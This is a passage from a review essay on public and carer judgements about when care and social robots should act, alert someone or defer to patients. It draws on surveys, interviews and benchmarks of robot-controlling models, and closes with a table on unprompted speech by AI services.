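
Severity mattered more for privacy actions than for autonomy actions. In the researchers' regression, the average share of respondents who permitted a privacy action rose from about 45% for the mildest condition to 67% for the most severe, while the share for autonomy actions rose from about 32% to 43%. The evidence that the two increases differ is borderline (p = 0.054). Two of the three most severe conditions are psychiatric, so respondents may have been reacting to doubts about Annie's capacity to decide as well as to how ill she would be.

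The ban on restraint has the broadest support, since respondents agreed on it for all eight conditions. But it may not extend to emergencies, because none of Annie's illnesses put her life at immediate risk. Sharkey and Sharkey, in *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (2012), point out that a carer shouldn't leap on an elderly person who opens a drawer full of kitchen knives, but may be right to if the person is severely suicidal.

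The survey also had no version with a human carer, so respondents might have given the same answers about a nurse. Later experiments by the same team suggest that judgements of robots and humans would differ only slightly. In *Humans and robots are nearly ethically equivalent* (2024), respondents generally rated robots' actions as slightly less ethical than the same actions by humans, and the gap depended on the scenario.

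### Telling someone is a form of deferring

A robot defers when it texts the doctor and leaves the next step to her, even if it has also stopped pressing the patient. It defers much less when it writes a note in a private file, since perhaps nobody will read it. The medication robot in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) can report a missed dose to a care worker at once or give the resident another reminder. The care worker also reviews a log of every interaction several times a week, so she finds out either way, and the robot's choice affects how soon.

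An alert can protect the patient's safety without force, which is probably why respondents accepted it for severe conditions, but it reduces her privacy. In another of Draper and Sorell's scenarios, Maria has leg ulcers and ignores her robot's prompts to walk around, but tells her nurse that she is moving more. Letting the nurse look at the robot's records may help the ulcers heal, but it also exposes Maria's lie, and she may become more guarded with a robot that is supposed to help her.

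How much an alert intrudes on the patient's privacy depends on who receives it and whether the patient had a say in that. A message to a friend Annie chose is easier to defend than one to a list she can't change. Participants in Draper and Sorell's groups thought agreements between users and providers, made before the robot enters the home, could help settle conflicts. For example, Annie could decide while she is well who should hear about a missed dose.

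This works less well for Louis, who has said no to fall alerts. His family could make the alerts a condition of his having the robot, but he might then agree only because he needs the help. Jenkins and Draper (2015) conclude that it can be right to limit older people's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. This reasoning could justify the alerts, since Louis may lose his independence if a fall goes untreated. It could also justify most other forms of monitoring, so it needs a threshold for how likely and serious the harm must be.

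### When to call a carer

People who look after someone with dementia have experience of deciding when to step in. In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) interviewed 14 of them for about an hour each about disorientation, such as when a person gets up in the middle of the night thinking it is morning. The interviewees were four family carers, three professional carers and seven practitioners, including nurses and an occupational therapist.

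Twelve of the 14 participants were open to a robot helping, as long as it supported the person and didn't correct her. One suggested the robot could say that it's dark outside and not yet time to get up. Ten wanted the robot to involve a carer in specific situations, such as a safety risk or uncertainty. Six caregivers wanted prompt, direct notice when someone needed to step in, and one family carer preferred a phone call because it signals urgency. Participants thought the right threshold depends on how disoriented the person is and on the time of day.

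They also wanted fewer interruptions. One mental health practitioner said it would be much better for everyone if the robot could get the person back to bed without disturbing the carer. A robot that reported everything as a precaution would defeat that purpose. If each of 40 residents in a care home set off one needless alert a week, staff would get nearly six a day and might start to ignore them.

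The interviews also cast doubt on the rule that a robot should always repeat its request. Several professionals said that repeated or badly timed correction can overwhelm people with dementia and make them agitated. Carers therefore sometimes deliberately do nothing, or go along with what the person believes. One said they sometimes tell the truth and sometimes don't, to reduce stress. The two findings don't contradict each other outright, because a missed medicine usually matters more than being wrong about the day of the week. But asking again can do more harm than Annie's respondents seem to have assumed, and a robot that goes along with a false belief raises the problem of deception.

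Akinrintoyo and Salomons did not interview people with dementia, and acknowledge that the experience of people with dementia may differ from what carers describe. People with dementia might object more to a robot that reports on them at night than the carers who would receive the reports.

### Asking before moving

A robot can also avoid overruling people by checking with them first. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, studied this with robotic furniture, which is not very social but does move around people at home. They interviewed four adults in their seventies and eighties about everyday difficulties, then interviewed them again after showing them videos of a cabinet with motorised drawers and a cart that carries things.

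Lee and colleagues report that participants often wanted the robotic furniture to ask for confirmation before it closed a drawer or moved, so that it wouldn't surprise or hurt them. They also wanted it to say what it was about to do and why. But they didn't want to approve every action. All four participants wanted the cart to come by itself when their hands were full, and two wanted the medicine drawer to open with a spoken reminder when a dose was due. One would let the robot approach as a chair only on request.

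These preferences are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. It comes from four people who watched videos and did not live with the furniture. The researchers had also built confirmation steps into the scenarios, which may have suggested the idea. Their summary of individual answers includes a request for advance notice of movement and one for adjustable drawer speed, but no explicit request for confirmation.

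A robot that asks for confirmation defers in advance, because the person affected makes the decision. This suits cases involving a drawer or a cart, where waiting for an answer takes a few seconds. It doesn't help with Annie's refusal, because her wishes are already clear.

### When there is no time, or nobody to ask

Graded responses work best when the robot can try something mild, see whether it works and still have time to try something else. The school fight often meets these conditions. NAO can call a teacher while telling the children to stop, and a teacher may arrive before anyone gets hurt.

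A longer list of options, however, changes very little in cases like the child in traffic. Pepper can shout a warning as it moves towards her, but if she keeps running, it has to either grab her or let her go. Asking her parents to confirm its decision would take as long as asking them to decide.

In the hospital, the robot can call a doctor, gather information about both patients and watch for changes. These steps are useful but only postpone the choice. If no doctor comes in time and there are only enough resources for one patient, the robot can't split them between the two, and treating neither is probably the worst outcome.

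An alert's usefulness also depends on who receives it. A text to Annie's doctor achieves little if the doctor reads it the next morning, and Louis may believe he needs protection from his family.

Nights in dementia care combine several of these problems. Eight of the people Akinrintoyo and Salomons interviewed said that disorientation is especially difficult at night, when few staff are on duty and relatives are away. One said that a resident might get from bed to the front door without anyone stopping them. A robot could tell the resident that it is still dark, suggest going back to bed and call the one carer on duty, who may be busy with somebody else. If the resident opens the door anyway, the robot must either block their way or let them walk out. Annie's respondents could not agree on restrictions such as blocking a doorway for the most severe conditions.

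## Which features of a situation change the judgement

Respondents allowed Annie's robot to do more when her illness was more severe. Researchers have looked for similar shifts by comparing tasks with different risks, robots with different owners and jobs, and respondents from different countries. Some studies changed one detail of a story, while others compared situations that differed in several ways.

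### Riskier household tasks

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, studied how much control people want over a robot that helps at home. They recruited a convenience sample of 21 people at an American university, all aged 18 to 34 and 18 of them women. Participants watched a video of Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm, and read about four versions of it:

- **Fully autonomous:** it does chores on command, and may start one without a command if it detects a need.
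- **User-programmed:** it learns from the user's demonstrations and then works by itself, though the user can take over.
- **Third-party-operated:** a professional controls it remotely.
- **User-controlled:** the user controls it remotely.

Stretch is hardly a social robot, but the fully autonomous version acts directly, and the third-party-operated one leaves the decisions to another human.

Participants rated their "sense of agency", the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences, on a scale from 1 to 5. The statistical model predicts a rating of 3.4 for the user-controlled robot, 2.5 for the user-programmed one and 1.5 for the fully autonomous one. Its coefficients imply a rating of about 1.4 for the third-party-operated robot, so people felt no more in control when a stranger operated the robot than when it acted on its own. For users who trust the operator, the predicted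 rating rises to 2.6.

Participants then ranked the four robots for eight tasks. The researchers dropped two tasks that had confused people.

| Risk | Tasks | Most often ranked first | Other rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Watering plants; fetching the mail | Fully autonomous or user-programmed | The two remote-controlled versions most often came last |
| Medium | Playing a board game with an ill mother; feeding the dog | User-controlled | Participants disagreed about second place |
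| High | Making a snack for a child with allergies; fetching medicine for the user after surgery | User-controlled, by a wide margin | Fully autonomous came last |

For the high-risk tasks, half of the participants mentioned the risk and said they wanted more control. One wrote, "I only trust myself here." For the low-risk tasks, more than a third worried about security or trust, such as a stranger seeing their packages and address.

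For the medium-risk tasks, 57% of participants ranked the robot operated remotely by a third party above the one programmed by its user. One participant compared the remote operator to a pet sitter, and another thought an elderly mother would feel less lonely if a person was controlling the robot. These participants wanted a human for company and care, and didn't necessarily expect better decisions. Trust also mattered. Everyone who mentioned distrusting operators preferred the user-programmed robot, but they made up only about a fifth of the sample, or roughly four people.

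The rankings are consistent with people wanting more control as risk rises, but they don't isolate the effect of risk. For example, the main difference between watering plants and playing a board game with a lonely mother is that the mother needs company. No task appeared in both a safer and a more dangerous version.

### Danger from the robot and danger from waiting

These results seem to conflict with those from Karlsruhe, where visitors wanted a robot to act at once because a child was in danger. The likely reason is that the child in traffic is already in danger, whereas a robot making a snack for a child with allergies may cause harm by getting it wrong, and the user has time to take over.

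The evidence is better for danger that the robot didn't create. For *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, Li, Milani and colleagues (2019) surveyed 435 people in China and 301 in the United States online. They wrote 15 scenarios about a domestic robot and published results for six. In one, an emergency arises while the respondent is in the bathroom, and the robot can barge in or knock first. Some respondents read about a fire and others about a burst pipe.

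People were more in favour of the robot acting without asking when there was a fire. The type of emergency explained about 10% of the variation in ratings (partial eta squared), more than the respondent's country did. The researchers assigned the type of emergency at random, so this is good evidence that greater danger makes people more willing to let a robot act without asking. The study doesn't show whether people would want the robot to call someone else first, because that wasn't an option.

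The vulnerability of the person affected also mattered. In another scenario, a robot keeps to the right in a hallway and meets someone walking towards it on the same side. Respondents were less willing to let the robot hold its course if the person was elderly or disabled than if they were a healthy adult.

### China and the United States

Li and colleagues used the same scenarios in both countries. Respondents rated each option separately, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so they could approve of several. The table gives the averages for five scenarios.

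| Situation | What the robot could do | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency while the owner is in the bathroom | Barge in | 4.56 | 5.35 |
| | Knock first | 4.79 | 4.32 |
| A dinner guest may be allergic to a dish | Interrupt and tell everyone | 3.56 | 4.49 |
| | Do nothing | 4.21 | 1.66 |
| A grocery order lacks payment details | Ask the owner | 5.35 | 5.97 |
| | Look them up in past purchases | 4.47 | 3.72 |
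| Someone asks about an outfit | Judge it honestly | 4.69 | 5.40 |
| | Be tactful | 5.14 | 3.94 |
| Someone is on the wrong side of the hallway | Keep to the right | 3.34 | 2.65 |
| | Move aside to accommodate them | 4.64 | 5.61 |

The researchers conclude that Chinese respondents generally see robots as freer to make their own decisions, while Americans see them as machines that should follow rules and their owner's commands. The grocery answers fit this, since Chinese respondents were more willing to let the robot find the payment details itself. But Americans were readier for the robot to intervene in the bathroom and allergy scenarios, so neither group consistently preferred a robot that acts directly. The researchers' other explanation, that Chinese culture has stricter social norms and puts more weight on other people's feelings, fits most of the table better.

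In the allergy case, both groups most preferred that the robot discreetly tell only the host, an option not shown in the table. This defers to a human and avoids embarrassing anyone.

The biggest difference, over doing nothing about the allergy, may have little to do with attitudes to robots. Li and colleagues point out that food allergies are less common in Asia and that people there take them less seriously. The survey also had no version with a human helper, so respondents may have been describing the manners they expect of anyone, human or robot.

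The Americans were also about ten years older on average, and the Chinese sample had a higher proportion of women. The Chinese averages lie closer to the middle of the scale, which could partly reflect a habit of avoiding extreme answers. But that habit can't easily explain why the two groups preferred opposite options for the bathroom and the outfit.

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) found a clearer cultural difference for AI in general. They surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each respondent read about one future application, such as a system that manages a home, and chose whether their ideal version "has autonomy" or "has little autonomy". Judging by the averages, about 76% of the Chinese respondents chose autonomy, compared with 48% of African Americans and 28% of European Americans.

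This supports Li and colleagues' general conclusion, but their bathroom scenario suggests that people can like the idea of an independent robot and still want it to knock before entering. The difference between the two American groups also shows that a national average can hide a lot of disagreement.

Some judgements may vary little between countries. For example, Komatsu and colleagues found that people in the United States and Japan similarly blamed a robot that failed to intervene.

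### Who owns the robot

In February 2015 the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, published the results of a poll with 325 responses in *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* on Robohub. The poll described two patients. Emma, 68, is an alcoholic who is too frail to fetch things for herself. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells her care robot to bring her a drink. Jack, 42, is severely obese and has lost the use of his right side after a stroke. His doctor has recommended a healthy diet, but he tells his care robot to bring him junk food.

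In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents said the robot should comply at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if someone else owned it. Answers shifted mainly from "always" to "never", while the shares answering "sometimes" and "often" stayed about the same. Almost half of those who said the robot should always obey a patient who owned it said it should never obey a patient who didn't.

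This large jump suggests that many respondents thought ownership determines who may give the robot orders. One wrote, "People should be able to do whatever they want with their property." In an earlier Robohub poll about self-driving cars, people gave a similar reason for protecting the passengers: "I bought the car. It should protect me." This argument differs from respect for a patient's autonomy, because Emma has the same right to decide about her own drinking whether she bought the robot or the hospital lent it to her.

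Respondents may also have inferred the robot's purpose from who owned it. If a hospital sends a robot home with Emma to protect her health, fetching her drinks defeats that purpose. The poll can't separate this reason from the one about property.

When asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on who owns it, respondents split evenly. Robohub contrasts this with the strong effect of ownership in the two cases, but the answers may be consistent. The share who would have the robot comply at least sometimes fell by more than 25 percentage points between the cases, and everyone who changed their answer could have been among the roughly half who said ownership should matter.

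Robohub doesn't report whether they did. Some people may have rejected ownership as a general principle but still let it influence them when they pictured a particular patient. The general question could also have made them think of an owner such as an insurance company, and few people would want a care robot to put an insurer's wishes before the patient's.

The poll is weak evidence of how common these views are. Robohub invited its readers to take part, so the respondents were people who read robotics news and chose to answer. The published results don't give their ages or countries. The change in their answers between the two kinds of ownership is somewhat more informative than the percentages, because the same people judged both. However, seeing both versions may have prompted them to treat ownership as important.

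Li and colleagues' survey, which had a larger sample, provides some evidence that people want robots to obey their owners. In their sixth scenario, a robot has witnessed an accident for which its owner may be responsible, and someone is investigating. Respondents preferred that the robot give evidence only if its owner told it to (5.40), ahead of always telling the truth (4.71) and giving only evidence that helps the owner (3.95).

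Ownership also affects what happens to a user's information. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) describes group discussions about robots that support wellbeing. Participants said they would feel under surveillance if their employer provided the robot, and worried that the employer might make them use it. They often used "robot ownership" as shorthand for control of the data. Respondents who distrust a robot owned by someone else may therefore object to what it reports about them as well as to whose orders it follows.

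### The robot's role

People may give a robot different amounts of authority depending on its role, such as coach, guard or messenger. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) summarises three studies with different results. In one, people felt that a robot should never have the authority to judge patients. In another, participants welcomed mild social pressure from a robot that got them to do therapeutic exercises. In the third, participants wanted a robot to act as a neutral third party and make patients do things they didn't want to do, such as take their medicine. Some imagined it using the doctor's voice.

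Role may explain these differences, but the studies also had different participants and tasks.

Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, compared four jobs more systematically. They showed videos to 298 people with healthcare experience in the United States, Mexico and Chile. The robots delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, monitored vital signs or helped people walk. All four jobs received high overall ratings, averaging between 5.5 and 6.6 out of 7, and the job explained less than 2% of the variation in each of the five measures analysed.

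The participants rated how useful, ethical and appealing the robots were, and none of the videos showed a robot overruling a patient, so the results don't show that a robot's role has little effect on whether people want it to act or defer.

Richards, Vythilingam and Formosa (2023) came closer to addressing that question in *Principlist-based study of the ethical design and acceptability of artificial social agents*. Artificial social agents include social robots and on-screen characters. In 2020, the researchers asked 268 students at an Australian university, 87% of them studying psychology, to rate 24 situations from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In four of these, an agent takes over something the user would normally do or goes against the user's wishes.

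| Agent | What it does | Average agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doll for a shy eight-year-old girl | Replies for her in a group chat | 2.41 |
| Personal assistant | Answers personal messages that its user has delegated to it | 2.66 |
| Guide for new students | Signs a student up for a study group | 2.61 |
| Therapist | Reports a user who may be suicidal, against the user's wishes | 4.23 |

The therapist is the exception, probably because a life may be at stake. But it also defers by passing the case to the authorities, while the other agents act themselves. Its rating is barely above the midpoint of 4 and the answers varied widely, so approval was far from general. The roles also involve different users and actions, so the table can't show whether students trusted a therapist more than a doll.

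Participants preferred suggestions to decisions. The student guide averaged 4.78 for suggesting that its user help a struggling student, compared with 2.61 for the study group. Whether the user was a stranger or someone close to the participant made almost no difference in any of the 24 situations.

### Ethical principles and personal values

Richards and colleagues designed each situation to uphold or breach at least one of five principles: beneficence, avoidance of harm (including protection of privacy), autonomy, justice and "explicability", meaning people can understand how a system works and hold someone accountable for it. They conclude that participants were most sensitive to autonomy, justice, explicability and the privacy of personal data.

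However, the participants never ranked the principles, and their ratings are a poor substitute for a ranking. In every situation mainly about autonomy, the agent violated it by making a decision for someone, but in the situations mainly about beneficence, no agent failed to help someone in need. The low ratings for agents that made decisions for people therefore don't show that participants value autonomy more than beneficence.

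The researchers also tested whether personal values predict these judgements. Participants answered 57 questions about 19 values, such as caring for people close to them, seeking pleasure and having power over others. Those who cared more about the people close to them tended to give more weight to justice and explicability.

Values plausibly matter, but this analysis doesn't show how much. The researchers say their model explains 99.5% of the principles. That figure appears to come from adding up the relative weights of the values, which total about 100% for each principle however well the model predicts. They don't report testing the model's accuracy on new people, and they turned to this method after a standard regression gave "ambiguous and unhelpful results". They don't claim that the patterns apply to other populations.

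### How firm the evidence is for each feature

Of the features that change people's judgements, danger that the robot didn't cause has the best experimental support, which comes from comparing a fire with a burst pipe. There is also experimental evidence that judgements depend on how ill a patient is and how frail someone in the robot's way is. In the outfit scenario, the relationship between the owner and the person being judged mattered to Chinese respondents but not to Americans. Studies with small samples have also varied the type of violence and who the aggressor was.

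The evidence on ownership comes from a controlled comparison in a poll whose respondents chose to take part. Researchers cannot randomly assign people a nationality or a set of values, so differences between countries may partly reflect age or other features of the samples.

The claim that people want more control over riskier household tasks is based on comparisons between unlike situations. This is also true of most of the evidence about the robot's role and of the contrast between the traffic and hospital cases in Karlsruhe.

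None of these researchers kept everything else the same while varying how long the robot had to decide, or whether the person it would defer to was nearby and competent. The Open Roboethics poll also grouped all other owners together, so it can't show whether people would judge a daughter's robot differently from a hospital's. The lack of evidence about time is probably the most important gap, because the case for acting without asking is strongest when the robot has only seconds to act.

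## Whether public judgements should set how robots behave

The developer of a care robot for people like Annie has to give it a rule for what to do when someone refuses a pill. The rule could come from an ethical theory, from software that finds patterns in examples, or from asking people what they would accept. The researchers who surveyed people about Annie recommend asking people, and they based their five rules for a care robot on the answers.

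Supporters of using public judgements to set how robots behave have three main reasons. The first is legitimacy. Human norms also depend largely on what a group will accept from its members, and asking patients, families and staff gives them some control over a machine that affects them. The second is transparency. Anyone can read and dispute a written rule such as "never restrain a person", whereas even developers often can't tell why a trained neural network chose an action. The third is that surveys can produce rules concrete enough to program. Researchers can ask the public whether a robot should text the doctor about a missed dose, which a principle like "do the most good" doesn't settle.

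### An elevator rule from eight people

The Open Roboethics initiative, which ran the poll about Emma and Jack, had earlier tried this approach on a smaller problem. A robot delivering mail reaches an elevator that can't hold both it and a person. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) describes how the team asked eight people online about twelve versions of the scene. The versions differed in whether the person was empty-handed, carrying something heavy or in a wheelchair, whether the person was waiting for the elevator or already inside, and whether the mail was urgent.

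Respondents ranked four robot behaviours: letting the person go first, doing nothing, telling the person to get out, and explaining that its delivery was urgent and asking whether the person was in a hurry. When the robot carried ordinary mail, they preferred that it let the person go first, and ranked telling the person to get out last. When the mail was urgent, they preferred that it explain and ask, and ranked doing nothing last. The person's situation did not change either result.

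The team then used the answers to train a learning algorithm. The algorithm tried behaviours in each scenario, receiving the largest reward for the one respondents considered most appropriate and the largest penalty for the one they considered least appropriate, until it reliably chose their favourite. The team installed the trained algorithm on a PR2, a large two-armed research robot, which finds the scenario closest to its situation among the twelve and does what respondents preferred. Open Roboethics Institute's *If a robot can't share the elevator, should it yield?* told readers that their answers would directly affect the robot's behaviour.

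The study shows that turning survey answers into working behaviour is fairly easy. The algorithm added little, since a table with twelve rows would have done the same job. Even two lines would be enough, telling the robot to start a conversation if the mail is urgent and otherwise to let the person go first. But if the person replies that she is in a hurry too, the rankings don't settle who gets the elevator.

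If a robot always picks the most popular option, its behaviour also doesn't show how narrowly that option won. According to the New Statesman, respondents agreed less when the mail was urgent.

In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, a later online study using almost the same scene, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) led participants to expect either a submissive or an assertive delivery robot. Participants accepted the robot less if it violated their expectations by giving a command or entering first. But the encounter was more effective when they expected an assertive robot and it then asked politely and went in first. Acceptance therefore depends partly on what people have been told to expect. This is a problem for rules based on surveys, because a manufacturer might make pushy behaviour more acceptable by advertising its robots as assertive.

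### What happens to people who disagree

The most obvious objection is that respondents disagree, as Annie's often did, so many rules would override a sizeable minority.

Averaging people's preferences can leave a minority with less than its share of influence. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined a proposal based on the Moral Machine, a website where millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The proposal represents each person's preferences as a list of weights for features of the people at risk, averages the weights across the population, and has the car follow the average.

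Feffer and colleagues analysed a simple population with a majority and a minority, each of which agrees internally. Let α be the minority's share of the population and φ the angle between the two groups' vectors, which is larger the more they disagree. The averaged vector lies at an angle ψ from the majority's, where

$$\tan\psi = \frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cos\varphi}$$

and the minority gets its way in a fraction ψ/φ of the disputed cases. If a quarter of the population is in the minority and the vectors are at right angles, it wins about 20% of disputes. If the angle is 150 degrees, it wins only about 9%. So the minority loses out most when it disagrees most.

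The result is worse if people misreport their preferences to get their way. The majority can then offset whatever the minority reports, and it wins every dispute whenever the two groups' strategies reach a stable equilibrium. This minority would also lose every dispute under a simple vote on each action.

One alternative is to pick a respondent at random and follow that person's preferences. This gives each group influence in proportion to its size and removes the incentive to lie, but Annie's treatment would depend on chance. Feffer and colleagues want people to deliberate about such disagreements, with an effective voice for disadvantaged groups, instead of relying on a formula alone.

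### When the majority is wrong

A rule could be unjust even if nearly everyone supported it. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of software trained on crowdsourced moral judgements, gives the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe hold. A machine trained on their answers could learn to discriminate. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall makes a similar complaint about the Moral Machine, whose users suggested putting dogs ahead of criminals.

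A more likely problem with care robots is that respondents decide for people unlike themselves. A rule that restricts an elderly patient's freedom does not yet affect younger respondents, who may not realise how much it would burden her.

What people accept can also differ from what is right, however many people answer. *What should AI see?* (2022) argues that the Moral Machine's results reveal more about people and their cultures than about how an AI should behave. Having a car distinguish homeless people from others could itself violate basic human rights, so a survey can't justify it. AJung Moon, who worked on the elevator study, told the New Statesman that the team wanted a robot that behaves in the way people *think* is right, and had set aside the question of what is right.

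### How defenders of surveys can reply

Disagreement is useful to a developer. If respondents split evenly, the developer can make the robot ask its user or let the user adjust its behaviour. Annie's researchers also expect people to agree more about a specific robot in a known setting, because people imagine different details when a story is vague. That is plausible, but some of the disagreement probably reflects differences in values, which more detail won't remove.

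Developers could guard against prejudice by first excluding actions that violate the law or basic rights, then surveying people only about the rest. They could also publish the robots' rules, which would make the rules easier to contest, provided somebody has to answer complaints. *A Word on Machine Ethics* argues that a society's ethics develops through disagreement and therefore requires a right to contest moral judgements, which a model that computes verdicts doesn't provide.

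These replies work, but they make the survey much less important. If legal limits and a complaints procedure protect Annie, much of the rule's legitimacy comes from those protections, and the survey is only one source of advice. *What should AI see?* similarly gives surveys an ethical role as part of wider public deliberation.

The Open Roboethics group later combined several sources of advice in a competition to design rules for a home robot. In one entry, described in Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?*, the robot followed the mother's priorities and would not deliver alcohol while she was out. Judges including lawyers and ethics professors assessed the entry, and Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* asked readers for their opinions in a poll.

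Surveys probably deserve the most weight on questions of manners, because whether a robot at an elevator is polite depends largely on whether people find it polite. Surveys deserve less weight on physical restraint or triage, because most people's approval wouldn't resolve a complaint from a patient who was restrained or went untreated.

Some projects nevertheless collect opinions on the most serious questions. California State University, Fullerton's *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Social Robots* asks visitors about assisted suicide and about whether a rescue robot should consider age, gender or social status. The answers are meant for training autonomous robots. This risks losing the transparency that made surveys attractive, since a model trained on thousands of answers may be as hard to inspect as any other.

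### How far to trust the answers

A survey's format can make people appear to have preferences they don't have. The Moral Machine survey seemed to show that people want cars to spare women over men, the young over the old and the rich over the poor. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that the original's trolley-style choice between two outcomes had produced this apparent preference for unequal treatment.

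Paulo and Bigman note that many people choose to treat everyone equally when they have that option. But "equal" can mean different things, they add, such as tossing a coin between two people or saving the larger group whoever is in it. The Moral Machine's website also had a page of sliders on which users could choose equal treatment, so the criticism applies only to its forced choices.

The same problem affects smaller studies, such as the Karlsruhe exhibit, which made people choose from set options. If a robot were programmed from such answers, its behaviour would reflect the researchers' list of options as well as the public's opinions.

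People also don't have to live with their answers to hypothetical questions. In earlier research on self-driving cars, described in Scientific American, nearly 2,000 people were surveyed. They thought a car should value passengers and pedestrians equally, but would rather buy one that put its passengers first. Even if both answers are sincere, a developer has to choose between what people want as citizens and what they want as customers. Someone might likewise approve of care robots that report missed medicine but not want one at home.

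Most of the samples are also convenience samples of online workers, students or readers of robotics news. Making them larger wouldn't make them representative of the public, because surveying more robotics enthusiasts only gives a more precise estimate of what enthusiasts think.

People may also answer differently on another day. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) points out that researchers who ask only once can't detect changes caused by mood, a new way of deciding or a real change of mind. In a study described in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), participants judged the same scenario again in later sessions, and some changed their answers. The changes seemed to have different causes in different people.

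Changes in people's judgements matter most for a robot tuned to one person, who may have been in an unusual mood when she set it up. In a large survey, random changes of mind mostly cancel out, but a lasting shift in attitudes would not, and it could leave a robot with an outdated rule.

It is unclear whether such a shift has happened as more people have started using AI. Nobody seems to have asked comparable groups the same questions about robots acting or deferring before and after chatbots became common. Comparing a 2018 study with one from 2026 can't show whether views shifted, because the stories, samples and scales also differ. Repeated sessions with the same people can't show this either, because they were not designed to track the spread of AI.

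### After people have worked with a robot

Most respondents in these surveys have probably never dealt with a capable robot. Annie's researchers cite a survey in 27 European countries in which more than half of respondents wanted robots banned from providing care. They contrast it with studies of care robots in use, which found generally positive attitudes. Experience may well reassure people, but those who agree to try a care robot probably liked the idea more to begin with.

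In *When Should Robots Intervene?*, Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026) had 32 volunteers work with a real robot in a simulated hospital storeroom. The volunteers were aged 19 to 65, and none worked in a hospital. Each played a nurse collecting food, drinks and pills for a patient with particular health conditions and dietary restrictions. Their only source of help was IVO, a two-armed mobile robot.

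Everyone did the task twice, once with each of two versions of the robot, in random order:

- **The continuous version** followed the volunteer around and offered help whenever they turned or moved. If they spoke without facing it, it could ask them to look at it.
- **The selective version** kept its distance unless they asked for help or the situation suggested they needed it. It answered them whichever way they were facing.

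The researchers expected volunteers to prefer the selective version, but 15 preferred it, 14 preferred the continuous version and 3 had no clear preference. Volunteers did find the selective version much less intrusive, rating its intrusiveness 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.88 for the continuous version (p < 0.001). The scale covered unnecessary interruptions, personal space, badly timed interventions and respect for autonomy.

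Those who preferred the selective robot valued their autonomy and felt less pressure. Many who chose the other one admitted it was more intrusive, but liked its company in an unfamiliar place. Some felt less supported and more isolated with the selective robot. Participants also had to do more themselves with it. They took 342 seconds on average to finish the task, instead of 303, and moved between tables more often. They rated the two versions about equally intelligent.

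A developer who looked only at the intrusiveness ratings would therefore have chosen a robot that nearly half of the volunteers liked less. Surveys that measure one value at a time can mislead in this way, because people who agree that a robot intrudes may still disagree about whether the intrusion is worth it.

The even split is uncertain. With 29 people expressing a preference, the true share who prefer the selective robot could be anywhere from about a third to 70%. The experiment also doesn't show that meeting a robot changes people's minds, because Hriscu and colleagues did not ask volunteers beforehand which version they expected to prefer. The stakes were also low, since IVO could pester people but never had to overrule a refusal or respond to an emergency.

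### What developers already build in

While researchers debate whose judgements should count, developers are already testing the models that will control robots. Their benchmarks include assumptions about what a robot should do.

In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested ten vision-language models, which process images and text and can plan a robot's actions. The benchmark they used has 8,707 household scenes, each with a generated picture and several possible actions. In one scene, there is water on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot could mop up the water so that nobody slips, or comfort her.

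Each model first chose the action it considered most appropriate. The researchers treated each choice as a win for the value behind the chosen action over the values behind the rejected ones. They then gave every value a strength *w*, such that value *i* beats value *j* with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}$$

Safety and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing) scored highly across the models, while privacy and the protection of sensitive information scored low.

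Han and colleagues find this worrying because earlier research shows that people care about privacy at home. However, they generated a candidate action for each of 17 values in every scene, even when little was at stake for that value. Some privacy actions may have lost because there was little privacy to protect.

The models' failure to follow instructions is harder to excuse. When told to prioritise a value that conflicted with their usual choice, they picked a suitable action only 13.4% to 24.6% of the time, depending on the model. Random choice would have picked one about 20% of the time. Even when a model correctly identified which value an action served, it usually failed to choose accordingly.

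A public survey would be of little use if robots ignored its results, but this problem looks fixable. Further training on the benchmark raised one model's accuracy in these conflicts from 18% to 78%. The ten models were also small ones used in robotics, so the most capable general-purpose models may do better.

Han and colleagues did not compare the models' choices with the public's. They took some of their categories from Li and colleagues' survey in China and the United States, but did not use the respondents' preferences. Language models wrote the scenes, the actions and the reactions of the people affected. Two of the researchers checked samples of this material for quality. Those checks show that the scenes are coherent, but they don't show what most people would want the robot to do.

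*PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench*, by Feng, Wang and colleagues at the robot company AGIBOT (2026), sets more definite standards for robots in places such as shops and restaurants. In one example, a child stands on a chair and climbs a shelf while a caregiver faces away. The robot is expected to alert the caregiver at once, without waiting to be asked. In other cases, it is expected to leave people alone, or to withdraw politely when they turn down an offer of help.

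The researchers played recordings to five AI services that process live video and sound, and noted when each spoke without being asked. The table covers 100 clips of hazards and 50 clips in which nobody needed help.

| Service | Spoke when there was a hazard | Spoke when nobody needed help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen Omni | 31% | 50% |
| Doubao | 24% | 22% |
| Gemini Live | 17% | 24% |
| GPT Realtime | 49% | 66% |
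| MOSS | 20% | 42% |

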